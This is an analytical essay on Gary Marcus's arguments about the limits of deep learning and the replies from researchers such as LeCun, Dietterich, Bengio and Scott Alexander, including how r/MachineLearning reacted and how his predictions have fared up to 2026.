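# Gary Marcus's critiques of deep learning and their reception on r/MachineLearning

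## What Gary Marcus argues about deep learning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks recognize patterns well but apply rules badly, and that they will not produce general intelligence on their own. He is one of the best-known critics of the way most companies build artificial intelligence. For his doctorate at MIT, he studied why children say "goed" instead of "went". He later founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

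r/MachineLearning is the Reddit forum for machine learning research, with about three million members in 2026. Its view of Marcus is of interest because many of the people there work with the very methods he criticizes.

### Networks, symbols and hybrids

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to map inputs to outputs by adjusting numerical weights. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, has input nodes for the pixels of an image, output nodes for the digits 0 to 9, and layers of "hidden" nodes in between. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one node affects the next. During training, an algorithm called back-propagation compares the network's output with the correct answer and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough labeled images, a picture of a 7 mostly activates the node for 7, even though nobody has programmed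 in a description of what a 7 looks like.

Symbol manipulation is computing with explicit rules and variables, as in algebra or ordinary computer programs such as word processors and databases. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program substitutes 12 for y and gets 14, and it does the same with any other number. Marcus admits that symbolic AI has failed too, doing poorly at recognizing images and speech and often proving brittle.

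Hybrid, or neurosymbolic, AI combines deep learning with symbol manipulation. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Marcus illustrates the idea with spell checkers. Older ones use rules about likely slips, such as swapped letters. Data-driven ones use records of how users corrected themselves after typing "teh". Google's search box needs some of each, since it can turn "cleopxjqco" into "Cleopatra" even though probably nobody had typed that before. In Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Marcus compared the two approaches to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate.

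### Why a network that copies even numbers fails on odd ones

Marcus's case is rooted in a 1997 experiment, described in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998). He trained small networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever number it is given. The numbers were written as ten binary digits, with one node for each digit. A network trained on all 1,024 possible inputs learned them, but one trained only on the even numbers failed on the odd ones.

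Marcus (2001) explains why using a smaller version with four binary digits in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. The places stand for 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 1010 is 10, and every even number ends in 0.

| Number | Input | Output of the rule f(x) = x | Output of a network trained on even numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0100 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 10 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| 14 | 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
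| 7 | 0111 | 0111 | 0110 |
| 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network turns 15 into 14. The reason lies in the formula that back-propagation uses to adjust a weight leading into an output node:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending node

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The rightmost output node has a target of 0 in every training example, so every correction pushes it toward 0. If it currently gives 0.6, the error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144, and the weight on each active connection into it decreases. The formula has no term for the other three output nodes, so their success at copying doesn't help this one. All four share the same hidden nodes, but the network still has to learn the weights from those nodes to each output separately.

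The weights leading out of the rightmost input node never change from their random starting values, because the formula for updating them also multiplies by that node's activation, which is 0 for every even number. When the network receives 1111, it copies the first three digits and generally puts a 0 at the end, as it did in every earlier example.

A program with a variable does not have this problem. It substitutes 1111 for x in f(x) = x and returns 1111, even if it has never handled an odd number, because the rule applies to any value of x.

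Marcus changed the learning rate, the number of hidden nodes and layers, and the order of the examples, and the network still failed. He also trained one network to copy every ten-digit number, odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. It could not reverse odd numbers, even though it had seen odd last digits when learning to copy.

The network's answer of 1110 is a sound inference, since the probability of a final 1 in the training data is exactly zero. Marcus doesn't call it a mistake, but he argues that people don't make the same inference. His evidence for adults was informal. He asked some, and they consistently answered with all 1s. For infants he had an experiment, described in *Relations between Variables*. He and three colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of nonsense sentences with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga", and then new sentences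 made entirely of new syllables. The babies attended longer to sentences that broke the pattern, like "wo fe fe", than to ones that kept it, like "wo fe wo". Since none of the syllables were familiar, Marcus concluded that the babies had learned an abstract pattern.

Marcus does not deny that a network can represent the rule. A network with one input node for the whole number and a single connection of weight 1.0 copies any number, and even the four-digit network would copy correctly if someone set its weights by hand. He argues that the four-digit network fails to learn the rule when trained on even numbers by back-propagation. His argument applies only to networks that train each connection independently. Convolution, a design common in image recognition, builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture, and Marcus later granted that this solves one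 class of problems similar to his. The experiment therefore shows a limit of certain networks under certain learning rules, and extending that conclusion to deep learning as a whole requires further evidence.

### The ten concerns of 2018

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus (2018) listed ten concerns about deep learning. The paper drew an angry response in January 2018. Marcus describes deep learning as essentially a statistical method for classifying patterns. Such a method does well at interpolation, where new cases fall between familiar ones, but badly at extrapolation, where they fall outside the familiar range.

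Four of Marcus's concerns are about having too little data or data that changes. He argues that deep learning needs a lot of data. The network that revived the field in 2012 trained on roughly a million pictures, whereas a person told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can immediately say who has one. He also argues that what networks learn transfers poorly to new situations. A widely shared video credited DeepMind's game-playing system with realizing that the best way to win at Breakout, a game about knocking bricks out of a wall, is to dig a tunnel. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a more efficient successor to that system failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

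Deep learning also depends on a largely stable world, so it suits Go, with its fixed rules, better than politics or the stock market. Its answers are often right, but users cannot fully trust them. Image systems have mistaken a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading comprehension test, the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

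Four more concerns are about things that the networks of the time did not represent, or represented badly:

- They had no natural way to deal with hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside another clause.
- They struggled with open-ended inference. A system that misses the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom.
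- Researchers had not integrated them well with prior knowledge. A network that learned how towers of blocks fall had to approximate the physics from pixels, without Newton's laws.
- They could not inherently distinguish causation from correlation. Taller children know more words, but growing taller does not teach anyone vocabulary.

The remaining two criticisms matter most to the people who build and use these systems. Networks are not transparent, so a doctor who wants to know why one made a diagnosis finds millions of unlabeled numbers. They are also hard to engineer with. Aircraft designers can build an engine from simpler parts with guaranteed performance, but machine learning has no comparable parts.

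The support for these points is uneven. Some rest on measurements by Jia and Liang or by Vicarious. But on common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, Marcus wrote only that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried deep learning. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the networks of 2017 and leaves open what later ones might do.

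Marcus argues that deep learning's need for large amounts of data, poor transfer, vulnerability to being fooled and trouble with inference can all be seen as extensions of the failure in the even-number experiment. He writes that deep learning does not yet have a general solution to the problem of generalizing outside the space of its training examples. For this reason, "more than any other", he argues for looking to different kinds of solutions to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ.

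Marcus wants researchers to supplement deep learning, not abandon it. "Deep learning is not likely to disappear, nor should it," he writes, comparing it to a power screwdriver, which is useful but doesn't replace hammers and pliers. He suggests systems that set their own goals, as children do when they play, and hybrids that use neural networks for perception and symbols for inference and abstraction. He also recommends borrowing more from psychology and setting harder tests, such as asking a system to watch any video and answer open-ended questions about it. His largest fear was that the field would keep refining one accessible class of models and neglect riskier ideas that might lead further.

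### What the "wall" was

Marcus had already warned in his 2018 paper that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". In his March 2022 Nautilus essay, he extended the argument to large language models (neural networks trained to predict text), such as OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 could write fluent prose, and many researchers expected that larger versions would fix its faults. One reason was the "scaling laws" that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in 2020. They found that a model's performance at predicting text improved according to a power law as they gave it more parameters, data and computing power. Each tenfold increase in, say, data cut the prediction error by about the same proportion. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

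Marcus made two objections to the scaling curves, in paragraphs that *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) identifies as central to the essay. First, he argued that the curves measure next-word prediction, which is not the same as the deep comprehension that true AI would need, and that AI researchers have long known that their tests can mislead. Second, he argued that the curves may not hold indefinitely, because scaling laws are observed regularities and are not guaranteed in the way a law of physics is. He compared them to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed.

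The second objection is correct, but it doesn't show when the trend will end, and the trend may continue for a long time. The first is harder to test because the Nautilus essay offers no measure of comprehension to replace the ones Marcus rejects. He relies on examples instead. In one, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die.

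He also pointed to signs that scaling was already faltering. Research at DeepMind and elsewhere had found weaker gains on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense in models even larger than GPT-3. By his account, a 2022 Google paper concluded that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

Marcus proposed hybrids that combine neural networks with symbolic programs. He argued that much of the world's knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and that making a machine relearn all of it is wasteful. Symbolic programs do arithmetic more reliably than neural networks, and engineers can formally verify them. Explicit symbols might also make networks, which are black boxes, easier to understand. As evidence, he cited a 2021 competition at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon for every round, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by a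 score of three to one. Marcus only "suspects" that the changing dungeons explain the result, and one game is weak evidence for a claim about intelligence. His better examples are actual hybrids, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go by combining neural networks with tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s for looking ahead through possible moves.

Marcus never defines the wall in the essay. The title is categorical, but in the text he writes only that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits" and is "perhaps" near diminishing returns. He does not predict that AI will stop improving, and he grants that bigger models become more fluent. His argument is best read as a claim that more data and larger networks will not by themselves produce reliable reasoning, truthfulness or understanding, and so will not produce general intelligence.

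Marcus has since described the claim in several ways. *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* (November 2023) listed six points, among them that hallucinations (confident falsehoods) were not going away and that large language models would not get to AGI without a new paradigm. Four months later, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he would slightly soften the original title to make clear that progress in some directions is not progress in all. *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (February 2025) framed the key claim as one about "pure scaling", which means adding only more data and computing power to the existing design of language model. *A knockout blow for LLMs*, a column in Communications of the ACM, narrowed the target further to the scaling of pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text.

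Different evidence bears on each of these versions. A large leap in what deep learning can do is strong evidence against the title's claim, but not necessarily against the claim about pure scaling, because almost any leap involves some new technique, and Marcus can then say that a new technique was needed. In the February 2025 article, he said this of models that spend extra computing time reasoning before they answer. He also counted one of them, DeepSeek's R1, as partly neurosymbolic because its training used a rule-based system to check some kinds of answers. Many systems would count as hybrids under such a wide definition. Researchers can best check the more modest claim in the middle of the 2022 essay, that increasing scale was ceasing to bring much improvement in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense.

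## Objections and hostility on Reddit and among researchers

### What is known about the forum

Most members of r/MachineLearning joined fairly recently. Yearly figures in *About r/MachineLearning*, a page in the online community directory The Hive Index, imply that the forum had fewer than 200,000 members at the start of 2018, when Marcus published his ten concerns about deep learning.

To keep the forum focused on research, its sidebar directs beginners to r/MLQuestions or r/learnmachinelearning, career questions to r/cscareerquestions, and AGI discussion to r/singularity. Moderators also remove insults and generally don't allow memes or off-topic rants, according to AI Expert Network's guide to the forum, *r/MachineLearning*. Marcus's arguments fit awkwardly into this scheme because they address both whether neural networks can extrapolate, which is a research question, and whether they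 will lead to AGI, which the sidebar refers to r/singularity.

There is little published evidence of what r/MachineLearning members think of Marcus. The best-documented reaction on Reddit dates from January 2018. No published account appears to cover the forum's threads on his 2019 debate with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", or his calls for regulation.

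Several research teams have studied how Reddit users discuss AI in general. For *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), Qi, Pan and colleagues at the University of Rochester searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM" and collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits (Reddit's forums), posted between November 30, 2022 and June 8, 2023. The most common topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent. Comments in seven technology subreddits used more positive and more negative emotion words than comments in three other subreddits, and the team concluded that the technology subreddits were more polarized.

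The differences were small, with a gap of about one extra word per thousand for negative emotion. A forum can also use more positive and negative emotional language without splitting into two camps. In University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI*, Jiebo Luo, who led the research, attributed the polarization to commenters' personal knowledge of the issues, but the study did not measure what commenters knew. r/MachineLearning was not one of the ten forums compared, so the result can't be applied to it directly.

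In *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit*, Yang, Han and Diesner (2025) followed 26 AI-related subreddits from 2005 to early 2023. They found that some topics, such as self-driving cars, faded while others, such as AI replacing workers, emerged. The abstract doesn't list the subreddits, so it's unclear whether r/MachineLearning was among them. The study examined which subjects people discussed and how, and did not measure support for Marcus.

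A Drexel University study, *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025), did include r/MachineLearning. It covered 230,576 posts about generative AI from 39 subreddits, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. Five crowdworkers labeled each of 2,690 sample posts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then labeled the full set. About 31% of posts expressed trust in generative AI and 26% expressed distrust, while most of the rest expressed neither. The main results pool all 39 subreddits, and r/MachineLearning supplied only about 2.5% of the posts, compared with nearly half from r/ChatGPT.

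Even a separate figure for r/MachineLearning would be a poor measure of its members' opinion of Marcus. The most common complaint in the distrustful posts was unreliability, which Marcus also criticizes, but a researcher can find ChatGPT unreliable and still expect better deep learning to fix the problem.

### The backlash of January 2018

Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* on January 2, 2018, and within 72 hours researchers were arguing about it on Twitter, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018), an article on an AI news site. On Reddit, some users objected that Marcus had ignored technical details and recent advances. They mentioned three in particular:

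- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) pair a network that produces images, for example, with one that tries to tell them from real ones. They can learn without labels.
- Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples.
- Zero-shot learning means recognizing a category without any examples, such as identifying a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

One Reddit user, whom Synced calls "Gwren", wrote, "If anything, I came out more convinced DL is the future". The name is evidently a misspelling of Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Synced's article doesn't name the subreddit. It may plausibly be r/MachineLearning, but a few comments in a news report would not show what the forum as a whole thought.

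The objection about few-shot and zero-shot learning is a good one because it directly addresses Marcus's complaint that deep learning needs huge amounts of data, while a person can learn a word like "schmister" from one definition. It is not decisive, because a system that learns a new animal from one photograph has usually trained on many other categories first. But the person who learns "schmister" already knows what a sister is and has had years of practice with language, so Marcus's comparison was somewhat unfair to deep learning.

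The most detailed objections came from Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine learning researcher who had chaired NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In the first of at least ten tweets, quoted in The Next Web's *That’s not how any of this works*, he called the article disappointing and complained that Marcus barely addressed deep learning's accomplishments, such as translation. He also objected to Marcus's description of deep learning as pattern classification, because networks learn representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. A translation system reads a sentence, stores a representation of it in memory, and generates a new sentence from that, whereas a classifier only chooses a label from a list. Dietterich said that this approach to translation worked better than anything symbolic AI had ever produced.

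Dietterich also described deep learning as a new style of programming, in which researchers assemble reusable parts, such as convolution and memory units, and training adjusts their numerical settings. This partly answers Marcus's complaint that machine learning lacks the dependable components that other engineers use, although these parts don't come with the performance guarantees he had in mind.

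Marcus and Dietterich argued again on Twitter that November, and Marcus replied at greater length in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). He granted that nobody had formally proved any limits on deep learning, but he cited "strong suggestive evidence" of them, including weak reasoning and poor language comprehension. He also described new work in which Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and others rotated pictures of familiar objects into unusual positions, and a standard network mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Marcus thought this showed that networks have trouble separating what is essential to an object from what often accompanies it, as snow accompanies snowplows. If so, networks do learn representations, as Dietterich argued, but those representations can be bad.

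Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook and one of deep learning's pioneers, endorsed Dietterich's tweets and made two charges of his own. He suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which uses examples that come with the right answers, such as photographs that people have labeled. Deep networks can also learn without labels, for instance by predicting hidden parts of their data. A complaint about the need for labeled examples therefore applies only to supervised learning, and it became much weaker once models such as GPT-3 learned from raw text.

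The charge doesn't refute Marcus's central argument. In his even-number experiment, the correct output was the same as the input, so nobody had to label the data, yet the network still failed on odd numbers. Training without labels also still requires a lot of data. GPT-3, for example, trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Marcus evidently knew the difference, since he recommended more work on unsupervised learning.

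LeCun also said that the number of valuable recommendations Marcus had made was "exactly zero". This was harsh, but LeCun's position makes it easier to understand. Three years earlier, in a review of deep learning for Nature, he, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that unsupervised learning would become far more important, so Marcus's advice on it was not new to him. LeCun disagreed with the advice to build hybrids, and he and Marcus had already debated, at New York University in October 2017, how much AI should borrow from cognitive science.

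### Whether networks can learn to use symbols

The strongest case against Marcus came in 2022, when Jacob Browning, who works on the philosophy of AI at New York University, and Yann LeCun responded in the magazine Noema to the claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. They exaggerate when they write that Marcus thinks deep learning cannot progress further, but they identify the underlying disagreement well. By their account, everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols. They disagree with Marcus about whether engineers have to build that ability in or a network can learn it.

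Browning and LeCun begin with how people learn to use symbols. Children learn long multiplication by practicing steps such as multiplying the right-hand column and carrying the extra value. Browning and LeCun describe a view that people learn all symbol use this way. On this view, words, maps and rituals are cultural inventions that help people cooperate, and each generation picks them up through general learning abilities. Marcus belongs to the opposing "nativist" school, which holds that people are born with a capacity for symbol manipulation and that learning fills in the details. His experiment with seven-month-olds gives the nativist side some support, since infants that young have had little time to learn cultural inventions, but detecting patterns requires much less than doing algebra.

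If people can learn to use symbols, perhaps machines can too. A network given enough examples of symbols used correctly might learn the rules the way it learns other patterns. Browning and LeCun point out that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA already had some logical and mathematical ability, though nobody had programmed the rules into them.

Browning and LeCun admit that systems like OpenAI's image generator DALL-E were unreliable. When asked to draw a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, DALL-E sometimes made the beagle pink or put the harness on the squirrel. Browning and LeCun see this as a partial success that can be improved on, because they think symbolic reasoning comes in degrees. On their reading, Marcus thinks it is all or nothing, so he would take the misplaced harness as a sign of a fundamental limit, because the system hasn't grasped the structure of the sentence at all.

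Browning and LeCun also object to hybrids on engineering grounds. Back-propagation works because a small change in a weight produces a small change in the error, which shows the algorithm which way to adjust the weight. A strict rule, such as carrying the 1 when adding, either applies or doesn't, so the algorithm has no slope to follow. They argue that a module of such rules would be incompatible with deep learning and would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. The difficulty is real, but engineers can sometimes get around it, as they did in AlphaGo by using back-propagation to train the neural networks but not the tree search.

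Finally, Browning and LeCun appeal to history. In the 1960s, critics said that neural networks couldn't handle non-linear functions, and back-propagation solved that in the 1980s. Later the networks were hard to train, then they lacked data and computing power, then they needed too many hand-labeled examples. Researchers overcame each obstacle, but their work on hybrids since the 1980s had not produced a "silver bullet". This history is a good reason to be wary of the word "wall". It is a weaker argument against hybrids, since neural networks also disappointed people for decades before 2012, and hybrids might overcome their problems too.

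Marcus replied in Noema with *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He accused Browning and LeCun of contradicting themselves, since they seemed to reject hybrids at the start of their essay and accept them as a possible way forward by the end. He could explain this only by supposing that they didn't count a system as a hybrid if it had learned to manipulate symbols. Marcus objected that how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how the finished system works, so a network that learned to manipulate symbols would still be manipulating symbols.

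Marcus is right to separate the two questions, but doing so makes his position easier to defend and less useful as a guide to building AI. If a system that learned its symbols counts as a hybrid, ordinary deep learning might produce one without anyone adding symbolic machinery, which is roughly what Browning and LeCun expect. His even-number experiment was also about learning, since suitable weights existed but back-propagation failed to find them. Researchers can test whether larger networks with better training can find such solutions.

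### Complaints about Marcus himself

Many of the complaints were about Marcus's conduct, which may also help explain why the exchanges became so bitter. The best-documented of these complaints come from Twitter, so they are evidence about particular researchers and not about r/MachineLearning.

In late November 2018, Marcus tweeted an interview in which Bengio said researchers needed to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality. Marcus added that this was "not unlike what I have been saying since 2012". Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, replied, "Saying it louder ≠ saying it first."

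Lipton had criticized his own field in print and had given Marcus a large amount of feedback on the 2018 paper. But he objected to Marcus taking credit for a point that others had already made, including Judea Pearl, who had argued more rigorously that fitting curves to data has limits. When a blogger wrote that Lipton was in effect admitting that Marcus was right, Lipton replied that he had nothing to admit, because he had never been on the other side.

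In his Nautilus essay, Marcus claimed only that, as far as he knew, his 2012 New Yorker article was the first to say that deep learning in particular would not be a panacea, and he allowed that he could be wrong. Deep learning had only just become famous that year, so others had had little time to say it. Who said it first has no bearing on whether it is true. If anything, Lipton's complaint supports Marcus's point about deep learning's limits, since Lipton thought they were real and already well known.

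Lipton also asked where Marcus's concrete solutions were. He later explained that critics don't need solutions, but he was bothered that Marcus sometimes attacked people working on one problem for failing to solve a much harder one, such as common sense, which Marcus had not solved either. LeCun was blunter and told Marcus to "stop making a career of criticizing it without proposing practical alternatives".

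Marcus took LeCun to be saying that someone who doesn't develop algorithms has no right to criticize, and called this absurd. "Science needs its critics," he wrote, adding that LeCun himself had criticized other approaches to AI. In at least one tweet, LeCun took a milder position than that. He accepted that a critic need not propose an alternative, but said that nobody gets credit for solving a problem without a solution. The lack of a working alternative counts against Marcus's claim that hybrids would do better, but it is not evidence that deep learning can do everything.

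The remark about a career also hinted that Marcus had more to gain from attacking deep learning than from improving it. His own company had used deep learning, so he was not a complete outsider, but he acknowledged that he was not an algorithm engineer. His persistence also annoyed people, though neither that nor a motive would make his arguments wrong. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, blamed his "incessant tweets" for reviving the old dispute between symbolic AI and neural networks. The company's founder, Andrew Ng, was one of the people Marcus had accused of overselling deep learning.

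A more serious complaint was that Marcus attacked opinions that nobody held. When he tweeted that people should stop pretending that object recognition was solved, LeCun replied sarcastically that this must be why Facebook had a huge team "pretending" to work on it. Marcus did have some evidence of overselling, though not all of it was good:

- In 2016, Ng had suggested that AI could do, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. This was a bold claim, but it falls far short of general intelligence.
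- The Nature review by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called for replacing rule-based symbol manipulation and, according to Marcus, said almost nothing about deep learning's limits. But it also predicted that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning.
- In a 2015 talk at Stanford, Hinton compared the belief in reasoning with formal symbols to the belief that light needs an invisible "aether" to travel through, a famous mistake in physics. This is Marcus's best example, because it shows that at least one leader of the field really did dismiss symbols altogether.

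Marcus explains the hostility partly by history. Symbolic AI dominated for decades while neural network researchers struggled for funding and respect. In his 2022 essay on the "wall", he argued that this left bad blood, and that when neural networks triumphed, their champions wanted nothing to do with symbols. He recalls that Hinton refused to clarify the aether comparison when Marcus asked about it. In 2018, he wrote that people usually ignore criticism of deep learning or dismiss it with personal attacks, and that something has gone "seriously amiss" when a field tries to stifle its critics. He was still making this point in 2021, in the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*.

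The old feud may well explain Hinton's contempt for symbols, but it doesn't explain Lipton's irritation well, since Lipton agreed with much of the criticism and still found Marcus's behavior objectionable. "Stifle" is also too strong a word, because Marcus debated LeCun in 2017 and Bengio in 2019 and published his replies in widely read magazines. Some of his critics were rude, but several of them also gave reasons for their objections.

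## What critics conceded and how the predictions have fared

### The debate with Yoshua Bengio

On December 23, 2019, Marcus and Yoshua Bengio debated for two hours at Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio directed. A year later, Marcus said the question had been whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach AGI, according to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020).

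Bengio and Marcus agreed on a good deal. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported common ground on hybrid systems. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, quoted Bengio's recent statement that current methods "seem weak when they are required to generalize beyond the training distribution", which describes the even-number failure in more general terms. Bengio was also looking for ways to make networks learn about cause and effect. Soon afterward, at a conference in New York, he compared deep learning's results to the fast, habitual thinking that Kahneman calls System 1, according to *Meeting of the Minds*, a report from DeepLearning.AI.

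Marcus and Bengio disagreed about the remedy. Marcus said that "expecting a monolithic architecture to handle abstraction and reasoning is unrealistic", while Bengio said that "sequential reasoning can be performed while staying in a deep learning framework" (both quoted in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, 2022). After the debate, Bengio bet that some form of deep learning would achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people perform. He expected it to have human limitations, such as coping with only a few levels of recursion (like a story inside a story). But he thought it would avoid a major weakness of older symbolic programs, which have to search through too many possible steps.

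Much of the argument that followed was about what "deep learning" means. The debate's web page, *The Best Way Forward For AI*, lists five pieces that Marcus and Bengio wrote on the subject between December 26 and January 1. Marcus called his first "The Deep Learning Pivot" and his second "A research program is not a set of techniques". In a later discussion, which MIT Technology Review published as *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020), Marcus said that Bengio had described being neurologically based as deep learning's only commitment.

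The definition matters because Bengio wanted to add a lot to the networks of the time. He had even talked about passing variables by name, a standard technique in some older programming languages. If deep learning covers any brain-inspired network that learns, Bengio's additions are still deep learning, and Marcus's criticisms apply only to early versions. If it means the networks Marcus described in 2018, Bengio had largely conceded that they were not enough. Defining deep learning so broadly has the same drawback as Marcus's very broad definition of a hybrid, because almost any success would then count as support for the approach.

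### Which concerns other researchers granted

By early 2020, Marcus could quote several prominent researchers in support of his 2018 list:

- **Data and transfer.** François Chollet, a deep learning researcher at Google, called AI systems "brittle, data-hungry" and unable to make sense of situations that differ slightly from their training data.
- **Trust.** A team at Facebook wrote that the best models learn to "exploit spurious statistical patterns in datasets" instead of learning meaning as people do.
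- **Extrapolation and causation.** Bengio accepted the first as a weakness and was doing research on the second.

Marcus selected these quotations, and none of the people quoted recommends symbols as the solution. Geoffrey Hinton rejected that solution outright. According to Marcus, Hinton said European investment in hybrid systems would be a "huge mistake" and compared them to gasoline engines in an age of electric cars.

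In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus himself conceded that the machinery of symbol manipulation does not explain how a system could learn, and that early hybrids had produced unimpressive results. He also discussed Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down common sense in logical form, and found its results uncompelling after thousands of person-years of work. He granted that deep learning might conceivably offer a genuine alternative to symbols, though he did not expect it to.

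Marcus made his clearest admission in February 2025, when he wrote that his 2022 essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He also acknowledged "one more huge advance" since the essay, but maintained that the essay was right in most other respects, because such systems still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

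### The question lists and the bets

Marcus and Ernest Davis often test language models with questions that any adult could answer. In 2019, Marcus told GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up. When he asked where the clothes were, it answered "at my mom's house". Another question was how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three more joined, and it answered seventeen.

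Later models answered many such questions correctly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed this out in 2022 to support his prediction that DALL-E's flaws would soon disappear too. Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He thought the newer models had simply seen more text, and that he and Davis could still break them easily.

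Alexander then put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a tiny sample, but the result shows a gap in Marcus's argument. A five-year-old presumably has some model of the world and still missed more than a quarter of the questions, so silly mistakes don't prove that a system lacks one. Correct answers don't prove that it has one either, especially if the questions were published before the system was trained.

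Alexander's main complaint was that Marcus could not name any kind of reasoning problem that GPT models would never solve. Marcus agreed that each version was better than the last, yet seemed sure that the improvement would stop short of human ability. Alexander thought the evidence left this open and put the odds at close to 50-50.

Marcus offered to bet that within a day he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. The bet would have been a poor test, since a model can improve greatly and still fail many questions that experts chose to expose its weaknesses.

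Marcus has proposed better tests elsewhere. In 2022, he offered Elon Musk $100,000 if AI could do at least three of five tasks by 2029:

- follow a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- convert ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Musk did not take the bet. In late 2024, Marcus made a similar one with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage wins if, by the end of 2027, AI can do eight of ten tasks, which again include converting proofs. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he does.

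Alexander also gave a 97% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would be significantly better than those of 2022 "by Gary Marcus' admission". Marcus's remark about a huge advance seems to satisfy this. Alexander gave a 66% chance that a model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems by then, for example by doing better than a ten-year-old.

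### The mathematics of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems the company had given the model. OpenAI listed 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a symbolic programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

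The next day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". He complained that OpenAI had not explained how the model worked, or whether Lean had guided the search for proofs or only checked them at the end. The complaint was fair, because OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

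Some evidence suggests that the model did not depend on Lean to find each proof. More than half of the results came without a complete Lean version. Later that month, OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed the next day. Marcus's second explanation remains possible, because OpenAI could still have used Lean heavily in training. But the quick Lean version suggests that AI is close to passing his test of converting proofs, although the test requires a system that can handle arbitrary proofs.

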